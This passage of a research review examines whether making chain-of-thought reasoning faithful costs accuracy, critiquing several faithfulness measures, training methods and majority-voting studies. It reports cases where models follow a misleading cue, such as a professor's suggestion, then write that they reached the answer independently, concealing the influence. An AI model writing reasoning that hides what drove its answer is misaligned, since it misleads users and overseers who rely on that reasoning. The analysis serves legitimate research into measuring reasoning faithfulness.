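Two results on GSM8K don't fit this account, because its math problems require written steps and have no answer options. Viteri and colleagues' model lost 6.2 points without access to the question, and forcing the comments and code in Faithful CoT to agree lowered accuracy by 5.0 points. So the losses are more common on easy multiple-choice tasks but not confined to them.

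The choice of baseline can create or hide an accuracy cost, as FRODO's results against two baselines showed, and so can the faithfulness score. Suppose a model scores 60% without reasoning and 90% with it. Between 30% and 50% of its answers must then change when the reasoning is removed, and this share is its reliance score. If better training raises the two accuracies to 85% and 92%, at most 23% of the answers can change. The reliance score falls even if the model still follows its steps whenever it needs them, and a chart of accuracy against faithfulness would appear to show a trade-off. Bentham and colleagues found a close link between accuracy and one such score, which suggests that the problem is common.

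Other scores have the opposite bias. Li and colleagues' measure of faithfulness compares the model's reasoning with a reference solution. If the similarity is 0.87, a right answer scores 0.87 and a wrong answer scores 0.13, so correcting the answer without changing the reasoning raises the score by 0.74. On PrOntoQA, this score rose by 5.6 points over majority voting. The paper concludes that better faithfulness brings better accuracy, but that partly follows from the formula.

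### Observations that would separate the two views

The two views make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run:

| Experiment | If the cost is inherent | If the cost is an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Allow longer and longer reasoning | The cost levels off above zero | The cost disappears, or never depended on length |
| Use harder questions that require written steps | The cost remains wherever the reasoning omits facts | The cost shrinks or disappears |
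| Add the missing facts to the reasoning by hand | Most of the cost disappears | Little changes |
| Match the training data and method of the baseline | The cost remains | The cost shrinks or disappears |

Viteri and colleagues come closest to the last of these, because they gave their two models nearly the same training. Their results support neither view cleanly. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are both multiple-choice tasks, but of the two, accuracy fell only on MMLU. Under the artifact view, the loss on GSM8K should have been small, but it was the second-largest. A count of how often the reasoning left out part of the question would make these results much easier to interpret.

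CoT Gradient's equal accuracy on ordinary math doesn't show whether accuracy would hold if the answer depended only on the reasoning, since the model could still see the question. Wang and colleagues show that part of CASE's training lowers an upper bound on how much the answer depends on the question once the reasoning is fixed, but CASE's mask can still let information about the question through.

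Liu and colleagues offer a finer measurement, which divides the information that steps take from outside their logical support into a part used by steps that lead to the answer and a part used by steps that don't. If most of it is used by steps that don't lead to the answer, a method could probably remove it without affecting accuracy. Otherwise, removing it is more likely to lower accuracy.

### One set of responses, several faithfulness rates

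These predictions concern accuracy, which researchers can check against an answer key. The evidence on faithfulness depends more on how researchers measure it.

*FaithCoT-Bench* relies on labels from two experts, who read more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models answering questions about logic, math, biology and common misconceptions. They marked a chain as unfaithful if it appeared to justify an answer chosen in advance or if its steps didn't properly connect.

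| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 52% |

The paper emphasises that correctness and faithfulness diverge, and says nearly 40% of chains fall outside the largest group, though its counts give 49%. In the same counts, unfaithful reasoning was more than twice as common with wrong answers as with right ones, so the two properties went together more often than not. As an example of divergence, the paper notes that Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B on AQuA's algebra problems (88.6% against 75.3%) but also had more unfaithful chains (26.0% against 22.0%). If the chains were divided evenly among models and tasks, each of those rates comes from about 74 chains, so the four-point gap in unfaithful chains could easily be chance.

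The labels are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that readers can't see how a model reached its answer. Skipped steps were the most common fault the experts marked, at 24% of the total, but a model that skips a step in its text may still have used the steps it wrote. Readers may also find more faults in reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, which would strengthen the measured link between faithfulness and accuracy.

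The usual tests often disagreed with the experts. *FaithCoT-Bench* scores each test from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful chains the test catches with the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful. On AQuA, the corruption test scored 66.7 for Llama, while truncation scored 10.7 for GPT-4o mini, almost the same as random guessing (10.1). Language models that judged the whole text generally agreed best with the experts, scoring up to 79.2. This is to be expected, because the judges and the experts both worked from the text, while truncation and corruption measure what the model does when the text changes.

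Even two ways of reading the same text can give different rates. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young returns to the 10,276 responses in which a misleading cue had changed a model's answer. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged the cue. Adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised the rate to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 put it at 69.7%. The gap was much larger for some cues than for others:

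| Cue | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion, such as a professor's | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing an answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Details of how a program grades the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For opinions, the keywords and panel counted 883 responses as acknowledging the cue that Claude did not, and Claude counted two that they did not. In many of the 883, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, analyses the problem, and writes that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

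Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's seems closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness, since the sample includes only responses where adding the cue changed the answer. If a model follows the professor and then writes that it reached the same answer independently, it mentions the professor but denies the influence.

The choice of measure also affects how useful a faithfulness method appears. A method that made models admit they had deferred to a professor could gain at most 2.7 points by the keyword-and-panel measure but up to 46.1 points by Claude's. Two papers using different measures could therefore disagree about whether the same loss of accuracy was worthwhile.

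### Whether an unmentioned cue makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava raise a more basic objection to tests that use cues: reasoning that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Besides replacing the reasoning with dots, they changed the model's weights until it had unlearned what an individual step contained, then checked whether its direct answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer, although none of these chains had passed the biased-prompt test.

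They also sampled 128 responses per question to estimate the probability that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the cue. With a professor's opinion as the cue, the probability reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. When metadata or a pattern of black squares marked the answer, sampling more responses made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness, and attribute much of the problem to tight limits on length. But they increased the number of responses, not the length of each one. If each response independently has a probability $p$ of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention is

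$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.13$ and $k = 16$, the formula gives 0.89, so the result for Gemma is consistent with a model that omits the cue 87% of the time. The formula rises with $k$ whenever $p$ is above zero, so random mentions would also produce a steady rise, contrary to their argument. A $p$ close to zero would be enough to explain the flat results for other cues. A user normally reads one response, so the figure for $k = 1$ matters most.

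Their judge was also unreliable. According to human labels, only 36% of the responses it marked as mentioning the cue did so, and it identified only 31% of the responses that mentioned the cue. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests using only responses that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held. The evidence that models can rely on reasoning that omits a cue is therefore stronger than the evidence that the omission is harmless.

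### Training for one kind of faithfulness

Comparing tests on finished text can't show whether improving one score will improve another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a method called FaithMATE. For each question, a model writes several chains of thought, and one faithfulness test ranks them. The model then learns either to imitate the highest-ranked chain or, through DPO, to prefer it to the lowest-ranked one. The researchers measured how the model's scores changed on the other tests. They used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

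Their tests included truncation, corruption, filler, the forgetting test and a paraphrase test. Truncation, corruption and filler all reward a model for changing its answer when its reasoning changes. In the paraphrase test, another model rewords the start of the reasoning without changing its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. This penalises a model that changes its answer too readily.

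Training on one of the four tests that alter the text improved the score on another test in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. The clearest conflict was that training on the corruption test worsened the paraphrase score in eight of 12 cases. That count alone is weak evidence, because a fair coin would give at least eight heads in 12 tosses about 19% of the time.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Sun and colleagues merged pairs of trained models by adding up the changes to their weights. These are results for Llama on OpenBookQA. The first three scores measure how much less likely the original answer became, so higher is better. The paraphrase score is best at zero.

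| Model | Truncation | Corruption | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on truncation | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on corruption | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Trained on paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Merged: truncation and filler | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |
| Merged: corruption and filler | 0.236 | 0.250 | 0.266 | −0.060 |

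All six merged models scored higher than the untuned model on truncation, corruption and filler, but worse on paraphrase. They seem to have become more sensitive to the text of their reasoning in general, including to changes of wording that should make no difference. On the truncation test alone, merging would appear to have tripled the model's faithfulness.

Training on the forgetting test transferred more reliably. It improved results on the text-based tests in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, though the LogiQA count leaves out Llama's imitation training. Training on a text-based test improved results on the forgetting test in 40 of 48 cases.

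Models trained on chains selected for faithfulness did not generally lose accuracy. On OpenBookQA, every trained model was more accurate than its untuned version, with average gains of 7.8% for imitation and 6.3% for DPO. On LogiQA, accuracy rose in 17 of 30 cases and the average change was less than 0.1%. But the untuned model is an easy baseline to beat, because fine-tuning can raise accuracy by itself. Showing what selecting for faithfulness contributed would require a comparison with models trained on randomly chosen chains.

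### Majority voting and a doubtful trade-off

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) provides striking evidence for a trade-off. It studies majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times with a chain of thought and the most common answer becomes the final one. Mehta gave four models 100 GSM8K problems and used one, five or 20 chains per problem. The study's reliance score is the share of chains whose answer differs from the one the model gives when told not to explain.

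| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Reliance score with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that Claude shows a clear trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy, and suggests that writing several chains makes it overthink and doubt correct answers. But the drop in accuracy is not statistically significant ($p = 0.58$), and 74.3% isn't a possible score on 100 problems. Voting can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always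 gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote of five samples would be right only 32% of the time.

The jump in Claude's reliance score is harder to believe. The model writes each chain separately, without access to the others, so asking for five instead of one can't make it less certain or change how often a chain's answer differs from the direct answer, apart from random variation.

The figures also contradict each other. With one chain, Claude was right on 78% of problems and its answer differed from the direct answer on 27%, so at least 51% of the direct answers must have been right. With five chains, 89.1% of the answers differed from the direct answers. If the individual chains were about as accurate as the vote, no more than about 37% of the direct answers could have been right. The problems and the prompt for a direct answer were the same in both cases, and Mehta used settings meant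 to make the direct answers repeatable. A likely explanation is that some direct answers were missing or unreadable in the runs with more chains, and the scoring counted them as different.

GPT-5.2's results are closer to what voting should produce. With five chains, its accuracy rose by 12 points while its reliance score hardly changed. Voting changes which answer the user receives, but not how any single chain of thought relates to its own answer.
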